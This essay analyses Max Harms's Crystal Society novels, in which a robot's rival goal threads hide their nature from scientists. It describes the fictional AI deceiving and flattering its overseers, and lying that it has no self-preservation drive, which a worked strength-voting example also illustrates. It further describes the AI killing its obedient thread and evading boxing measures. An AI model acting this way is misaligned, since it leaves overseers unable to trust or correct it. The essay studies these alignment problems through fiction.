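# Max Harms's Crystal Society novels: an artificial mind of rival goals tells its own story

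## What are the Crystal Society novels, and who wrote them?

The Crystal trilogy is a series of science-fiction novels by Max Harms, an AI researcher who lives in the western United States. Harms self-published all three volumes, *Crystal Society* (2016), *Crystal Mentality* and *Crystal Eternity*. The story opens in 2039 in a university laboratory in Rome, where scientists are studying a robot called Socrates. Its mind runs on a crystal computer that seems far too advanced for humans to have made. Several competing programs, each with its own goal, share the robot. They hide this from the scientists, who want Socrates to have one mind and come to believe that it does.

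One of these programs, Face, tells the story. She wants to understand human beings and to have them adore her. In the novels, this is her Purpose, the one thing she pursues for its own sake. She calls the group her society and the other programs her siblings, and together they control a robot she calls Body. Her siblings care about other things, such as knowledge, cleverness or safety, and most of them find people tedious.

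In a late 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Harms compared the first novel to the film *Inside Out*, in which the emotions in a girl's head argue over what she should do, with an android in place of the girl. He had started writing before the film came out in 2015. In *Sociedad* (2021), the licensed Spanish translation of the first novel, the scientists write the AI's original "goal threads" on purpose, so Harms simplified a little when he said in the interview that the AI splits into parts without the humans knowing. The scientists expect the threads to merge into a single self because they are closely interconnected and share one body. The threads never merge, but they pretend that they have, and they create new threads that nobody on the team designed. They create one of these, Face, when the scientists are about to switch the robot off and none of the existing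 threads understands people well enough to talk them out of it.

A strange prologue comes before all this. The narrator, speaking from some later time, addresses readers who she believes are prisoners in a false world. The god who built that world is her sister, and humans made them both. She promises to tell how she rose to godhood herself, so it is clear from the first pages that the newborn program in the laboratory will end up with enormous power. The prologue also justifies her explanations of hardware and software, since she can't be sure her readers have computers.

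### The world of 2039

According to its Goodreads blurb, *Crystal Society* is set in a future where automation has put hundreds of millions of people out of work. Medicine gives the rich a taste of immortality while famine and poverty spread. Private companies have helped carry people to the moon and beyond, but the bases there serve as government trophies and hideouts for extremists. Humans made first contact with an alien species in 2023, and the aliens' ship then took fourteen years to reach Earth. The aliens brought no wisdom or technology, and they have no mouths or normal language. They stay in orbit without explaining themselves, while their computers broadcast warnings that humans are perverts.

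An obvious guess is that the crystal came from the aliens. People built the robot's head, skin, sensors and limbs, and hundreds contributed to its software, but the half-metre crystal in its torso is more advanced than anything the siblings can find on the web. At the end of the first chapter they ask a scientist whether it came from the alien mothership. Readers don't get his answer because Face, the narrator, has no interest in aliens and is watching his eyes move instead of listening. Harms makes good use of this device in the opening chapters, where Face has one goal and leaves out anything that doesn't serve it, even when readers would want to know.

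The man with the eyes is Sadiq Naresh, a 66-year-old Indian-born scientist who is fond of Socrates and is working to merge the goal threads. The university's board has put his opponent, Mira Gallo, in charge of ethics. Gallo thinks the machine is always a danger and would rather disconnect it than wonder about it. Their quarrel drives the early chapters, and the siblings' lives depend on who wins.

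Several less important colleagues also appear often. Slovinsky, at 26 the youngest of the senior scientists, has robotic eyes and feet and a computer in his skull. He is one of the main developers of WIRL, a program that joins such part-machine people into a collective consciousness, and he considers a machine that rewrites itself healthy. Yan Chun leads the work on vision. Bolyai, a Hungarian in charge of the control systems, spends one session making the robot juggle two Rubik's Cubes while solving both. The scientists answer to a board of directors, which includes Angelo Vigleone and decides whom to hire and how much to tell the world.

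On the third day of Face's life, the United States Army arrives to guard the project. Terrorists have destroyed a laboratory in Shanghai that worked on connecting minds to machines, hostility to technology is rising, and the Italian prime minister has agreed to let the American soldiers in. Their captain, a young woman from Wisconsin with the single name Zephyr, tells Socrates in passing that it is the first "person" outside the service to recognise her rank. Four of the siblings immediately notice the word "person", which none of the scientists has ever used for them.

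### The author and his aims

Harms told 80,000 Hours that he fought with his teachers as a child, and that his parents then took him out of school and largely let him direct his own education. He taught himself calculus from a textbook. He later spent a few years in college but left without a degree because money was short, the financial crisis hit, and his new college refused some of his credits when he moved across the country. He worked at a startup before joining the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky and known for arguing that a machine much smarter than people would probably kill everyone.

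Max Harms published the first novel, *Crystal Society*, before he started at MIRI in 2017, the year given on MIRI's *Max Harms* page. The biographical note in the book describes him as an AI researcher and software engineer whose life revolves around the rationality community, which grew up around the website LessWrong and its interest in clear thinking. He had already run a training programme in critical thinking, given talks on cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and helped MIRI in some capacity. His hobbies included Lojban, a constructed language. It seems fair to read *Crystal Society* as the work of someone who knew MIRI's arguments well before he was paid to develop them. His later research concerns corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it, which is also a subject of his novel *Red Heart*.

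Harms's idea for the trilogy began as a disagreement with a common forecast. He told 80,000 Hours that in 2014, many people who thought about advanced AI expected a "singleton", a single system that would get ahead first, stay ahead and take over. Harms asked what would happen if there were several AIs, and then put them all in the same robot. He still thinks a singleton is possible, though he observed that many closely matched models and laboratories are now competing.

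That last comparison gives the novel slightly too much credit. The siblings share one body and will die together if the scientists unplug it, so they have much stronger reasons to get along than rival companies' models, which run on separate machines and can operate independently. The book is a better thought experiment about a divided mind than about a market of competing models. Harms also describes it as an exploration of minds in general, and it includes aliens and one chapter from a dog's point of view.

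Harms calls his work rationalist fiction, meaning that the author may choose an interesting starting point but must then work out what would realistically follow, without bending events to suit the plot. He was discussing *Red Heart* when he said this, but the first Crystal novel has a two-word motto in its opening pages that means there will be no miracles. An author who is already convinced can still strongly influence where the story goes by choosing the starting point. Harms also thinks that fiction reaches people who would give up on an academic paper, and that readers who feel for the characters will take the danger more seriously. He concedes that concrete detail makes a story feel more probable while making that exact story less probable, and he advises changing the details to see whether the danger goes away.

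### How the books came out

Harms began writing in 2014. The first book was out by January 28, 2016, the date of a review on Goodreads, and its copyright notice also gives 2016. The same Goodreads page lists January 22, 2017 as the date of first publication, but that is probably the date of the Kindle edition shown at the top of the page.

Goodreads dates the second volume, *Crystal Mentality*, to January 17, 2017, five days before the first book's Kindle date, which would make sense if Harms had put the first book on sale to accompany its sequel. The Spanish edition of the second novel, *Mentalidad* (2021), gives the original's copyright date as 2018, while that of the third, *Eternidad* (2021), gives 2017. The second volume is unlikely to have followed the third, so 2018 looks like a slip or the date of a revised text. Both sequels probably came out in 2017, *Crystal Mentality* in January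 and *Crystal Eternity* later that year.

Writing as Raelifin, his name on LessWrong, Harms later said of the novels that he "just slammed them out there with pretty minimal effort". In the preface to the first book, he promises that it will always be free to everyone, under a licence that lets anybody copy or adapt it for non-commercial purposes. He also promises that it will enter the public domain on January 1, 2039, the year in which the story takes place. He warns of adult content, advises readers who dislike science and mathematics to skip the book, and tells readers who are afraid of clowns that it has some juggling but no clowns.

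Harms reserved the rights to the two sequels, but by June 2021 a Goodreads reviewer was directing readers to free copies of the whole trilogy on Harms's website. By then Artifacs, a small Spanish publisher, had translated all three books with his permission and was giving the translations away. Another reviewer mentions an audio version of the first two-thirds of *Crystal Society*, made by a podcast that had started with Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction.

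It is unclear when the Crystal books first came out in paperback. Some time after finishing *Red Heart*, Harms said he had made paper copies only "just recently". But Goodreads, which hosts shurain's *Review of 'Crystal Society' on 'Goodreads'*, lists a 558-page paperback dated March 27, 2016, from CreateSpace, a print-on-demand service for self-published authors. Harms may have forgotten an early edition or been thinking of a new set of all three books. Either way, people mostly read them on a screen.

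### Four ideas the story relies on

The novels take for granted some ideas that were familiar on LessWrong in 2016 and to few people outside it.

**Alignment** is the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers, or humanity, want. Harms treats it as two problems. The first is that nobody knows exactly which goal to give the AI, because philosophers have argued for thousands of years about what is good. The second is that even if engineers knew the right goal, they couldn't see what drives a machine's behaviour when they train it by rewarding good behaviour. Even an innocent goal can go wrong. Gallo warns her colleagues that a robot built to protect itself may disconnect its own ears so that it can't be ordered into danger.

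**Boxing** means keeping an AI safe by limiting its contact with the outside world. Socrates may not walk around without permission, one of the programmers believes the team has filtered its web searches, and the staff can unplug it. Gallo has little faith in these measures. She argues that there may be a way out even if no human can think of one. She compares the team to cryptographers, who also have to stop attacks they haven't imagined, but says the team's mistakes could end all organic life on Earth.

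The **orthogonality** thesis holds that high intelligence can go with almost any goal. A machine that could outthink everybody might care only about growing coffee beans. Harms says many people expect a machine to become kinder as it gets smarter because they became kinder as they grew up and learned about the world, but a machine isn't a human child. He told 80,000 Hours that most critics now accept the thesis but call it irrelevant, because they think engineers will simply build machines that care about the right things. He doesn't think this answers the thesis, which was aimed at people who believed that making a machine smart would be enough. In his view, whether engineers can instil the right goals is still the alignment problem.

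**Instrumental convergence** is the observation that very different goals give reasons to seek the same means. Harms's example is money, which a coffee grower, a person who longs to be famous and a campaigner against factory farms all want. Staying alive, having knowledge and keeping one's goals unchanged are useful in the same way. The one prominent doubter that he knows of is the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who, according to Harms, expects machines to have no instinct for self-preservation because they didn't evolve. Harms replies that a machine wouldn't need the instinct, because while people value life for its own sake, a machine would want to stay switched on simply to get its work done.

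Face reasons this way moments after waking up, in a passage Harms wrote about a decade before that interview. She finds that she has no inborn urge to survive and asks herself what would be wrong with dying. Her only objection is that the dead can't know whether anyone adores them.

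## What does each part of the AI want, and how do those goals go wrong?

When Face wakes up, she joins five siblings who each want one thing as completely as she does. The scientists wrote Vista, Wiki, Dream and Growth, and the siblings made Safety themselves. The robot also runs a silent program called the Advocate, which protects the siblings from one another. Face says "obsessed" is far too weak a word for her family, because they are their goals and don't just have them.

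These goals cause trouble because each sibling cares about one of them and nothing else. None of them sounds dangerous, and most teachers would be glad of a pupil who wanted to observe closely, learn facts, think cleverly and improve.

### The goals the scientists wrote

Vista wants to perceive the whole universe in perfect detail and from every point of view. A farmer might see a weed where a hunter sees a leaf that an animal has just bitten, and she wants to see both. This should make her a good lookout for her siblings, who might miss something important while thinking about their own goals. But on the day Face wakes up, Vista is supposed to listen to Naresh while the others are busy, and she gets so interested in how well his trousers fit that nobody hears a word he says for fourteen minutes. When Naresh finds out, he is furious, and Vista notices his skin changing colour and his voice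 getting louder and hopes to find out how much further these changes can go.

Vista's Purpose gives her no reason to care more about a man's anger than about his trousers. The scientists had already tried to fix a similar problem with an earlier Vista, who kept staring at the lines on marble pillars and the grain of wood. They deleted her and installed a modified version the next morning. Face thinks the old Vista would have kept listening to Naresh, and blames the new one's lapse on her youth. If Face is right, the repair made things worse, at least for a while.

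Wiki wants to know everything there is to know, and he usually insists on telling the truth. On Face's first evening, Marco, a programmer who taught the robot to play football the week before, asks whether Socrates remembers him. Wiki is about to reply that the siblings have deleted the football program because it was useless, and don't remember Marco's face because he isn't important. This is all true, and Wiki thinks it will stop Marco from wasting their time. Face blocks the answer because she can tell it would hurt their reputation.

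Later that evening, Gallo warns her colleagues that the machine would kill a child just to learn something, if its calculations favored doing so. Wiki is pleased that she has worked this out. Face gets Socrates to say that he would do it only for something vital, such as the cure for a plague. Wiki objects that he himself would kill a child to learn something trivial if he were strong enough and could get away with it. Face tells him that the answer is still true of the group, since she and probably some of the others would try to stop him.

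Dream wants to be clever, and he doesn't much care whether anyone uses his ideas. If somebody asked him to add two and two, he would try not to say "four". When Wiki wants to ask Naresh where the crystal came from, Dream refuses, because he sees nothing clever in asking a question just to learn the answer. Wiki then challenges him, as the creative one, to work out how the answer could lead to a hundred new ideas. Dream admits that he has lost the argument and resents it. He agrees to ask the question but puts Wiki to sleep for an hour so that Wiki can't hear the answer. While they argue, the robot doesn't reply to Naresh, and the same kind of silence made him lose his temper earlier in the day.

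Growth wants to become stronger in every way. When the siblings describe him to Gallo, they mention his interest in mastering skills but not in gaining reputation and physical resources. He also causes the worst crisis of the opening chapters. Naresh starts pacing and muttering, and one of the siblings remembers that Naresh did the same before the scientists deleted the previous Growth. Most of the siblings think this is irrelevant, but the new Growth makes Body ask Naresh whether he is going to kill one of them.

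The question leads Naresh to realise that the goal threads see themselves as separate beings, and Gallo to suspect that the machine is afraid to die. She soon wants to disconnect the whole system, so Growth's attempt to protect himself nearly gets all the threads killed.

### What happened to the obedient sibling

The scientists also wrote a fifth goal thread to keep the machine safe. It valued obeying people and serving their interests. Slovinsky calls it "three laws", after Isaac Asimov's fictional rules that robots must not harm people, must obey them and must protect themselves. He demonstrates it by telling the robot, Socrates, to raise his arms. Socrates obeys, and Slovinsky compares him to a well-trained dog.

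Gallo is furious with him, partly because he has misremembered the third law as a rule against a robot hurting itself. She says the team never used Asimov's laws, because an intelligent mind can't run on laws and has to weigh one value against another. A robot with an absolute rule against harm would have to switch itself off forever to avoid a one per cent chance of somebody stubbing a toe. The team therefore made Socrates value obedience and non-violence far more than anything else. Gallo fears that something else could still outweigh them in the wrong situation.

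The siblings are arguing about Sacrifice, a thread that is already dead. They have killed every version of her the scientists made, as Wiki tells Face while Body makes a speech. The first Sacrifice fought against everything that humans hadn't asked for. She kept using up her strength, the currency siblings spend to steer Body and trade for help, until the others discovered that they could kill her. The scientists noticed when the robot refused orders, so they destroyed the four survivors and rebuilt all five threads. The second group learned to hide their thoughts from Sacrifice, killed her, and then did everything the scientists asked as if she were still alive. The scientists eventually caught them and started again. The present siblings killed their own Sacrifice as soon as they could.

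The scientists put all of the robot's concern for obedience into one program, and the other programs got rid of her. None of the remaining siblings cares about obedience, but when Slovinsky gives his order, the robot obeys because none of them has a reason to refuse. His test can't distinguish a machine that values obedience from one that is pretending. Even Gallo, the most worried person in the laboratory, is too optimistic, because she imagines a mind that cares about obedience more than anything else and might make a terrible exception.

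Harms makes Sacrifice easy for the others to kill by giving her very little sense. She never saves her strength for long or makes a deal, and she doesn't try to protect herself even when she knows they are going to kill her. A cleverer program with the same goal would have wanted to live, because a dead program can't obey anyone. She might have traded favours with Growth or helped Wiki with his research in return for their cooperation, and the others might have tolerated her. The story is a good argument against keeping a machine's obedience in a part that its other parts can remove, but a weaker one against giving a machine an obedient goal at all.

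### Why deleting Safety would not help

The second group of siblings created Safety after killing Sacrifice. They all needed to stay alive to pursue their goals, so they made a brother who wanted survival for its own sake. He got them killed, because one of the scientists noticed that the robot was avoiding dangerous situations, and the tests that followed showed that Sacrifice was missing. Wiki suspects that the scientists thought she had somehow turned into Safety.

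The present siblings have a Safety too, and they hide him. Naresh assures Gallo that the team has removed the machine's desire to go on existing and that Monday's tests confirm it. He is wrong, and he would still be wrong if Safety were dead, because all the siblings have a reason to protect themselves. If the scientists switch them off, Vista can't see anything and Wiki can't learn anything. The scientists can't remove this reason by finding and deleting a single program.

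Dream takes advantage of this confusion to calm Gallo down. He tells her, through Body, that self-preservation is a goal and that Socrates has no thread with that goal. This is a lie, because Safety has that goal and is still alive. It is also misleading about the other threads, because Dream mentions only what they want for its own sake, and they want to survive as a means to their other goals.

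Safety's Purpose makes him want protection more than anything, but he can't risk letting anyone ask for it. When the American soldiers arrive, he promises Face strength if she can convince them that the robot is worth protecting, and threatens her if she provokes an attack. Face has Socrates say that he is relieved to have them there. The soldiers' captain, Zephyr, smiles, but Safety is terrified that the scientists will take the remark as a sign of self-preservation.

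Safety also finds it hard to tell a real danger from an imaginary one. While the siblings are secretly trying to get around the limits on their web access, they find Zephyr and her lieutenant in a laboratory. Safety assumes the humans have caught them and immediately starts planning what to do. Face and Vista point out that the soldiers are sitting comfortably and could be there for many other reasons, and most of the siblings ignore him.

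### Why the siblings made Face

Growth proposes a new sibling as soon as Gallo threatens to disconnect them. Another sibling wants to escape, but the last attempt failed quickly and left them paralysed for nineteen days. They decide to talk as if they were one mind, then realise that Gallo may guess they are only doing it to stay alive. One suggests saying they did it to spare the humans some work. Another asks how far humans trust claims of altruism, and nobody knows. Growth repeats his proposal, and this time most of them agree.

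Face is no use in the emergency. She can't tell a mouth from an eye, and Vista estimates she will need five to eight minutes before she can perceive people even roughly. The others decide they can't wait, so Dream talks Gallo out of disconnecting them while Face concentrates on what it feels like to move a mouth.

The siblings seem to have given Face a goal because they needed a mind that could learn about people for itself. They wanted advice about scientists, and a program that gave advice but had no goals would have been safer for them, but none of them knew enough about people to write its instructions. Face explains that an ordinary computer is a tool that follows instructions, while a mind also needs a purpose and the ability to learn.

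The other siblings could also have studied people themselves. Each can split off a smaller part of itself to work on a separate task, but the more it splits, the less intelligent each part becomes. Face says that the society created her and Safety so that somebody would always attend to their common needs under pressure without the others having to divide their minds. The others also didn't care enough about people to study them properly, whereas Face will happily spend days learning what a frown means.

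The siblings therefore have good reason to create somebody who cares about people, but they give Face a much bigger goal than they need. They want a few scientists to leave them alone, while Face wants every human being to love and fear her, and to think about her as much as she thinks about them. Her goal won't go away when the scientists calm down. The siblings also give her enough strength to take control of Body within moments of her birth, and she is surprised that they trust her with the means to destroy them.

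The siblings repeated the scientists' mistake on a smaller scale. The scientists wrote a program that valued obedience because they wanted a cooperative machine, and the siblings wrote one that valued adoration to keep the scientists friendly. Both groups chose a goal that would produce the right behaviour in the situation they had in mind, without thinking hard enough about what else it would produce.

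### How Face wins over Naresh

Face's treatment of Naresh, one of the kindest people in the laboratory, shows how her Purpose turns into deception. He sometimes asks the robot's permission before a test, which none of the other scientists does, and he nearly always answers its questions. Face wants him to think as highly of her as possible and has no wish to hurt him.

She begins by studying Naresh. She keeps a long file on everyone she meets and writes programs to imitate their behaviour. She learns from records of earlier conversations that Naresh thinks of himself as a great teacher and loves to hear others say so. She thanks him for his help with human manners, and he smiles. She reasons that he will help the siblings and think well of them as long as he sees Socrates as his star pupil.

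Naresh then gives the robot a lesson in advanced mathematics, which Face finds horrible. She leaves a small part of herself in charge of the robot's voice and uses the rest to look up the people she has met. At the end, she makes the voice sound childlike and mentions that she has been searching the web for information about Gallo. Naresh tells her off for not paying attention.

Wiki wants to correct Naresh. The siblings can easily do several things at once, and Wiki says their problem is that they aren't clever enough for the mathematics. Wiki argues that unless they tell Naresh this, he will think they aren't trying and that he can solve the problem by making them concentrate. Face disagrees about the mathematics and says Naresh doesn't need to know their limits. She says he likes teaching but not being taught, and the more human he thinks they are, the better. Wiki gives in because Face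 has paid for the time. Socrates apologises and promises to try not to get distracted again.

A pupil who wanted to please a teacher might easily say the same thing, but Naresh is one of the people responsible for finding out what this machine can do, and Face has just decided that he is better off not knowing. She needed his good opinion, flattery was the easiest way to get it, and the truth would have spoiled the flattery. None of this required her to dislike him. A January 2016 Goodreads review calls the siblings "essentially sociopathic subagents" (subagents are parts of a mind with goals of their own) and adds that they are surprisingly sympathetic, and both descriptions fit Face.

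Face soon does the same to other people, telling each of them something different. Gallo is afraid of a machine that can change itself, so when she asks why the robot suddenly sounds human, Face falsely tells her that Bolyai helped fix its voice. Wiki punishes Face for the lie by taking a little of her strength.

When Gallo's marriage ends, the board replaces her as head of ethics with Myrodyn, who has no doctorate and is rude about people who do. Naresh and Bolyai get angry with him. This delights Face, who would probably gain less if everybody in the laboratory got along. She believes that angry people divide the world into friends and enemies, so she has Socrates defend the value of a doctorate.

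Face's goal includes honesty in a way, because she wants to know people and have them know her. Her first pleasure in life comes from realising that the scientists are studying her. Yet she gives up being known in order to stay alive and be liked. When Gallo asks for a list of the robot's goals, the siblings leave out Face and Safety, and fill the list with Sacrifice, who is dead, and a thread for unity that never existed. Naresh grows fond of Socrates without knowing that Face exists.

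A better goal for Face would have to count only admiration that Naresh would still feel if he could read the siblings' private conversations. It would also have to include some concern for Naresh himself, so that misleading him would be a loss by her own standards even if he never found out. Neither change would be enough alone. If admiration is all she wants, she has a reason to make Naresh into someone who would forgive her anything. If she cares about him but still insists on staying switched on, she may decide to lie to him for his own good. The siblings had only a few seconds to write her goal, and they were focused on their immediate survival.

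A comparison with present-day AI is useful, although Harms wasn't writing about chatbots. Developers train a modern language model, partly by rewarding the answers they want, and whatever goals it has come from that process rather than from a Purpose someone wrote into it. Suppose that people give a chatbot's answers higher marks when the answers flatter them, as Naresh would have done with Face. Training on those marks would make the chatbot more flattering, even if none of its developers wanted this.

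Face knows what she wants from her first second of life, and she makes plans to get it. A chatbot could have no plan, only a habit of agreeing with people that it picked up in training. Naresh only ever sees a polite and grateful student, so it would be hard for him to tell the two apart.

### Different goals, same needs

The siblings illustrate orthogonality. Face wakes up able to reason and with access to her siblings' memories. She understands almost at once what each of them wants, but this doesn't make her want it too. Wiki can know exactly why Marco's feelings matter to Face and still not care about them. The example makes orthogonality easier to believe, because the siblings disagree about what matters without any of them being stupid or misinformed. It doesn't prove that real machines would be the same, since Harms decided what the siblings would care about.

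The parts disagree much less about what they need than about what they want. Wiki objects even to small lies, but he agrees that Socrates should tell the scientists he truly cares about helping humanity, because the lie is so valuable. Vista wants only to perceive things, yet she secretly works out how to delete the robot's knowledge of language, which would let her charge the others for translations. She gives up the plan when Face starts asking questions about it. The others could soon have learned the languages for themselves and would have punished her for the betrayal.

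The same thing happens when Dream announces that he has found a way to send messages over the internet. Most of the siblings have had little interest in the problem, and Safety seems bored by the explanation. Then Dream mentions that they could earn money and pay people to do things for them, and everybody starts listening. Face had only wanted to send email and read Gallo's page on a social network. Now she imagines buying a statue of herself for every city, or hiring people to carry a huge banner that reminds passers-by to think about her. She admits these are bad ideas but expects to have better ones.

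While the siblings are stuck in one robot, their shared needs mostly keep them cooperating. They all want Gallo to leave them switched on, and none of them loses anything if the others survive too. Money and power are different, because Wiki can't spend money on research once Face has spent it on statues. By the third novel, *Eternidad*, the siblings have built a base from the remains of an alien ship. They fight one another for control of it and for the piece of crystal they all need to think.

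## How do rival goals share one robot, and could a real mind work this way?

The siblings share one mouth and one pair of arms. If Wiki wants to discuss gravitational waves while Face wants to flatter somebody, Body can't do both at once. The siblings settle these conflicts with strength, which works partly like money and partly like votes.

### How the siblings decide what Body does

A sibling who wants Body to say or do something first puts the idea into a memory that all the siblings can read. The others can support it, reword it or object, and if enough of them like the result, Body carries it out. When Gallo asks Socrates for a status report, Safety drafts an answer, the others approve it, and Body recites it. Many proposals fail. Vista wants Body to stand up and feel the arms of some unusually muscular students, but the others refuse because the scientists haven't given it permission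 to move.

The siblings think much faster than Body talks, so they can argue about the end of a speech while Body is still saying the beginning. If they need longer, they have Body say it needs a moment to think.

A sibling who can't wait, or who expects the others to refuse, can spend strength to make Body act anyway. This takes more strength when the others resist. When Gallo tells a room full of people that the robot would kill a child, Face wants to deny it aloud. Safety fears attracting attention, Wiki thinks Gallo is right, and Face has already spent too much strength that day to overrule them. She then suggests that Body shake its head instead. Safety minds this less, and Wiki thinks the gesture is too vague to do any harm, so Body silently shakes its head while Gallo finishes.

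Harms includes a rule that makes it hard for the strongest sibling to stay in charge. When one sibling overrules the others, the strength she spends gradually passes to them, so over time each sibling gets a roughly equal share of control over Body at the moments that matter most to them.

The economist Alessandra Casella proposed a related system for human committees in *Storable Votes* (2005). Members who don't care much about one decision can save their vote and cast two on a later one, which lets a minority win on the subjects it cares about most. In the siblings' system, the losers also collect what the winner spent.

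This could tempt Wiki to object to everything Face proposes, however harmless, and collect what she pays to overrule him. The system works only if a sibling's compensation depends on how much the decision really hurts his goal. It helps that the payments are automatic and outside the siblings' control.

### How the siblings earn strength

When one sibling helps another's goal, strength flows from the sibling who was helped to the helper. Face calls this gratitude, although it happens whether or not she feels grateful. On Face's first day, Vista helps her pick out human faces, and Face feels her strength draining away as she learns. Vista, who doesn't care about Face at all, helps because she wants the strength and somebody who can talk the scientists out of killing them.

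The siblings can also give one another strength on purpose, as when they all give Wiki a little for the boring job of putting a Rubik's Cube back as it was. They can borrow strength or sell information for it. Vista asks Face for a small amount before she will answer a question about hearing. Her answer reveals a secret about how Body processes language, and Face goes straight to Growth to pass it on. But Vista has already told Growth and all the others, probably to get the credit.

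The goals don't always have time to haggle. While Gallo's colleagues are waiting for Socrates to defend himself, Dream tells Face he has some ideas but wants payment before sharing them. Face offers only the gratitude he will earn if the ideas are any good. He accepts, but she had already thought of the first one.

A sibling can't refuse to give strength in return for useful help, which can be dangerous. Face is almost out of strength when she asks Wiki how to get an email address. He doesn't know, and part of her is relieved, because a good answer would have used up the reserve that protects her from being killed.

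For the most part, though, this arrangement gives the siblings a reason to help with goals they don't share. Growth has studied economics, and he helps Socrates explain to the scientists why a robot would want to trade with people, using an argument from the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo. Even if Socrates were better than humans at both mathematics and writing stories, he would gain by concentrating on mathematics, where his advantage is greatest, and getting his stories from humans. Face is impressed and wonders whether her siblings specialise for the same reason. Vista and Wiki may both be better off trading than either would be alone with twice the brainpower.

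Ricardo's argument shows that trading with somebody can be better than leaving her alone, but not that it's better than killing her and taking what she has. The siblings don't mention this limit to the scientists. The siblings could have traded with Sacrifice, the obedient thread, but they killed her instead.

### Forced sleep, deletion and the Advocate

Siblings with enough strength can also put another sibling to sleep. A sleeping sibling can still think and defend himself, but he can't see, hear or act. When the newborn Face panics in front of the others, Growth warns her that they will put her to sleep for a while if she doesn't calm down.

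Dream shows how one sibling can abuse this power. His speech to Gallo saves all their lives, and their gratitude makes him so rich in strength that he can do almost anything. When he and Wiki quarrel about the crystal, he at first wants everyone except himself to sleep through Naresh's answer. The others object, so he puts only Wiki to sleep and threatens to punish anyone who sells Wiki the answer. Dream spends a lot of strength on this, which limits his power but doesn't help Wiki. Some of that strength passes to Face, who uses it to keep Naresh talking until Dream takes over.

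Killing a sibling is worse because the victim can't be compensated afterwards. Wiki tells Face that killing a sibling is also much easier than creating one. A sibling's main defence is her reserve of strength, so an unpopular sibling must either let the others do what they want and fail at her goal, or fight them and spend the strength that is keeping her alive.

The majority has a reason to kill Sacrifice. If five siblings share Body equally, each has it for a fifth of the time, and with one gone the others get a quarter each. A sibling who thinks further ahead should worry, because three of the remaining four could then kill him and get a third each. He would be safer if they all protected even the siblings they disliked. But Sacrifice opposed nearly everything the others wanted to do, so each could probably assume that the killing would stop with her.

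The Advocate is supposed to prevent this. When Face first notices the Advocate, a huge, silent presence that seems to be watching, she is terrified until Wiki explains. The earlier groups of siblings had no Advocate, and Wiki suspects that the scientists added her to keep Sacrifice alive. The Advocate's power never runs down, and she doesn't compensate the others for anything. If they force a sibling to sleep, she presses them to wake it. In a 2020 Goodreads review of the first novel, David Thomas describes her as a safeguard against the siblings ganging up to delete an unpopular one.

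But the Advocate has already failed to protect a sibling once. The present siblings killed Sacrifice while the Advocate was fighting to save her. As soon as Sacrifice was dead, the Advocate lost interest, because she cares only about the living, so the killers had nothing more to fear from her. Wiki considers the Advocate very powerful and very stupid.

Naresh still believes that Sacrifice is working perfectly. The Advocate could have corrected him, and would have been much more useful if she had, but nobody gave her the job of telling the scientists.

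The Advocate also makes it riskier to create a new sibling, because the others can't easily reverse the decision. One Goodreads reviewer asked in June 2021 why the siblings create equal partners. They could have created a temporary helper who had to keep persuading them to let it live. This would have suited the society better than Face does, but the helper would have had a strong incentive to exaggerate how much they needed it.

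### A worked bargain

The numbers in this example don't come from the novels. Suppose Face has 30 units of strength, Safety has 50 and Wiki has 20. A researcher asks Socrates whether any part of him wants to stay alive, and Face wants him to say no. Wiki objects to the lie and spends 15 units to block it. Face spends 10 units in favor of it, which isn't enough. Safety fears what the researcher will do if she hears the truth, so he adds another 10. Face and Safety win 20 to 15, so Socrates lies.

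Immediately afterwards, Face has 20 units left, Safety has 40 and Wiki has 5. Wiki is most vulnerable at this point, because he has almost nothing to defend himself with if the other two try to put him to sleep or kill him. Without the Advocate, he would have to hope that they still found him useful.

The 20 units that Face and Safety spent then gradually pass to Wiki, whom they overruled. For this example, we assume that Wiki's 15 units pass equally to the two siblings he tried to stop, that the researcher believes the lie, and that Safety automatically gives Face 5 units in gratitude for thinking of it.

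| | Face | Safety | Wiki |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the argument | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Just after Body tells the lie | 20 | 40 | 5 |
| After the overruled siblings receive compensation | 27.5 | 47.5 | 25 |
| After Safety pays Face | 32.5 | 42.5 | 25 |

Wiki loses the argument but gains 5 units, so he can resist more strongly next time. Face gains 2.5 units. Both gains came from Safety, who would probably say that his life was worth the loss.

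The lie harms the researcher most, but she has no strength to spend on stopping it, and Wiki, the only sibling who defends the truth, isn't doing it for her sake. If he had thought the lie would help him learn more, he would have spent nothing to oppose it, and Face could have told it for much less strength.

### Can a mind consist of other minds?

The idea of a mind as a society is older than the novels. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued that intelligence comes from many simple processes, which he called agents. One of his examples is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder relies on others that find a block, pick it up and put it on top. None of them understands towers, and Builder does little more than switch the others on in the right order.

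Minsky's agents also compete. The child may want to go on building, knock the tower down or go to eat. Minsky suggested that when the agents under a larger one can't agree, the larger one loses influence and another takes over. If two ways of playing with the blocks conflict for too long, the child stops playing and goes to dinner. The siblings have no such rule. When Dream and Wiki argue about the crystal, Body stands there and ignores Naresh until Face uses the last of her strength to answer him.

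The siblings are also far more complicated than Minsky's agents. Face can remember, plan, lie and enjoy herself. A reader called Ajam complained about this on Goodreads in 2021, after giving up on the first novel about a sixth of the way through. He thought Harms had avoided explaining a thinking machine by filling it with smaller thinking machines.

This is a fair criticism if the novel is meant to explain how matter can think. Minsky at least tries to explain that, by making his agents simpler at each level until nothing mysterious is left, but Face and her siblings are about as hard to explain as Socrates would be if he had one mind.

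But Harms knows about this problem, because Face points it out in the first chapter. Dream has to tell Gallo how the robot repaired itself, so he compares its thoughts to a pack of dogs in a mansion and its goals to handlers who call them in different directions. He says the robot has now put a single head handler in charge. Naresh nods, but Face sees at once that this only moves the problem into the head handler's mind, which still has to balance all the goals. Face thinks Naresh accepts the story because his own mind feels unified and he imagines the handler's does too.

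The novel is instead about how a mind with several goals would behave. A reader can learn something about this without knowing how its parts think, much as an economist can study trade between two companies without knowing how their employees' brains work.

In *Multiagent Models of Mind*, a series of LessWrong posts begun in 2019, Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI and psychology, tries to describe a divided human mind without treating its parts as little people. One of his starting points is the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's theory of consciousness, in which many unconscious processes run at once and compete for a limited workspace. Whatever gets into the workspace becomes available to the rest of the brain. The siblings' shared memory is similar. They think most of their thoughts in private, and Face can't add anything when Dream and Wiki have filled the common space with their quarrel.

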